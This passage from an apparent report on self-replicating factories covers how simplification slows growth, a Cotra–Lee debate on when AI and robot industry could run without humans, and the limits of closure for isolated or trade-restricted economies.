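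Metzger and colleagues also happen to use a factor of 2.5. They assume that the first machines built from poor lunar alloys weigh 2.5 times as much as the originals and take correspondingly longer to make. The factor falls to 1.5 and then to 1 as the industry learns to make better materials. These figures are assumptions, not measurements, but they give a rough idea of what simplification does to growth. If a share s of all capital becomes c times as costly to make, then, ignoring wear,

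new growth rate ≈ old growth rate ÷ (1 + s(c − 1))

If simplification makes a tenth of capital cost 2.5 times as much, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.69 a year, and doubling takes 12 months instead of 10.5. Growth falls by about as much in the late-input calculation when 1 percent of capital takes four years to arrive. If all capital costs 2.5 times as much, doubling takes 2.2 years. Simplification is therefore a practical remedy for a few scarce parts, but using it throughout the economy would slow growth considerably.

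Feynman accepts poorer tools because a small, simple system may copy itself sooner. He estimates that an ordinary robot-run machine shop would need 25 weeks to copy itself, five times as long as an Autofac. But this speed advantage lasts only while starter packs keep arriving.

### Know-how as an input

The NASA group counted information as part of closure, since a factory also needs the knowledge to run its machines. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, applies a similar idea by asking when AI systems and the industry that supports them could keep growing even if every human died. She thinks they could reach that point within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

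In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance that AI will no longer need humans within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Much of his doubt concerns the robots' hands, reliability and repair costs. A robot would not be much use if a worn elbow motor sent it back to the factory every week. Most of that doubt disappears if robots can do all human work, as this report assumes, but Lee's point about know-how still applies.

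Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. His reason is that thousands of workers know things nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, since automating the work is profitable. She also expects future AI to work out what is missing by reading, experimenting and learning from mistakes.

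Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion, pointed out that companies have less reason to train AI for obscure tasks far up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these tasks, much as language models learned many kinds of writing at once. That is plausible for handling and assembly, but less so for making a chemical whose recipe a single company keeps secret.

Ordinary machining also relies on this kind of knowledge. At the commenter's former company, robots could run machining cells unattended for six hours or more. Workers still changed worn cutting tips once or twice a shift and then spent 30 to 60 minutes getting the dimensions right. On some jobs they cleared tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes. A part that wasn't quite clean could give a false measurement, and the machine would then adjust itself wrongly and spoil the next part or two.

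Know-how has an advantage over every other input because AI systems can copy it almost for free. A second chip plant needs its own machines, but it can reuse the settings discovered at the first. Feynman relies on this for the Autofac, which would ask a human for help with a new problem and share the answer with every other Autofac. To keep the amount of human help constant, the number of unsolved problems per machine has to halve each time the number of machines doubles. Feynman hopes this will happen but says he can't prove it.

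Missing know-how should therefore delay a process once rather than in every doubling. The length of the delay depends on how many experiments must be done in sequence. If engineers need eight successive rounds of test wafers and each round takes three months, the work takes two years, however clever they are. Lee's figure of decades applies to a world where all the experts vanish at once. A robot economy that took over working factories could learn from the people who run them, provided their employers agreed.

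### Growing inside the world economy or apart from it

A robot economy that expands in an industrial region such as Shenzhen starts with suppliers for everything it needs. Its growth may still depend on how fast those suppliers can expand, but it doesn't have to make every part on one site. According to one reply to Feynman, a self-contained Autofac would make no sense there. It would be more useful where freight is expensive or people are hard to support, such as the Arctic, a desert or the Moon.

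The minimum size of some plants is also a problem for an isolated site. Feynman guesses that the smallest sensible steel mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs, so the first few thousand would have to import steel or waste most of the mill's capacity. The problem is worse for chips. Freitas and Merkle note that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of them, which makes them an obvious import for a 100-ton factory. Minimum plant size hardly matters in an economy with millions of robots, because one plant can supply so many of them.

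Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, accepts incomplete closure for this reason. His proposed colony makes simple machines from local material, imports the most complicated ones from Earth and relies on human operators. Even so, he thinks designing the system for shaping and assembling parts could take hundreds of thousands of person-years of expert work. That is far more than the commenter's estimate for the Autofac, which suggests that little is known about how much work such a design would take.

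A trade barrier, unlike freight costs, can cut off even inputs that are light and easy to ship. A large country behind a barrier may have all the steel, concrete and electricity it needs and still lack a chip, a magnet or a grinder that fits in a suitcase or on one truck. Small items are easier to smuggle and stockpile, but stocks don't last long in a fast-growing economy. If output doubles every year, enough stock for five years at the initial rate of use lasts only 2.2 years. A country that needs three years to build a replacement plant and learn to run it would need enough for ten years at that initial rate.
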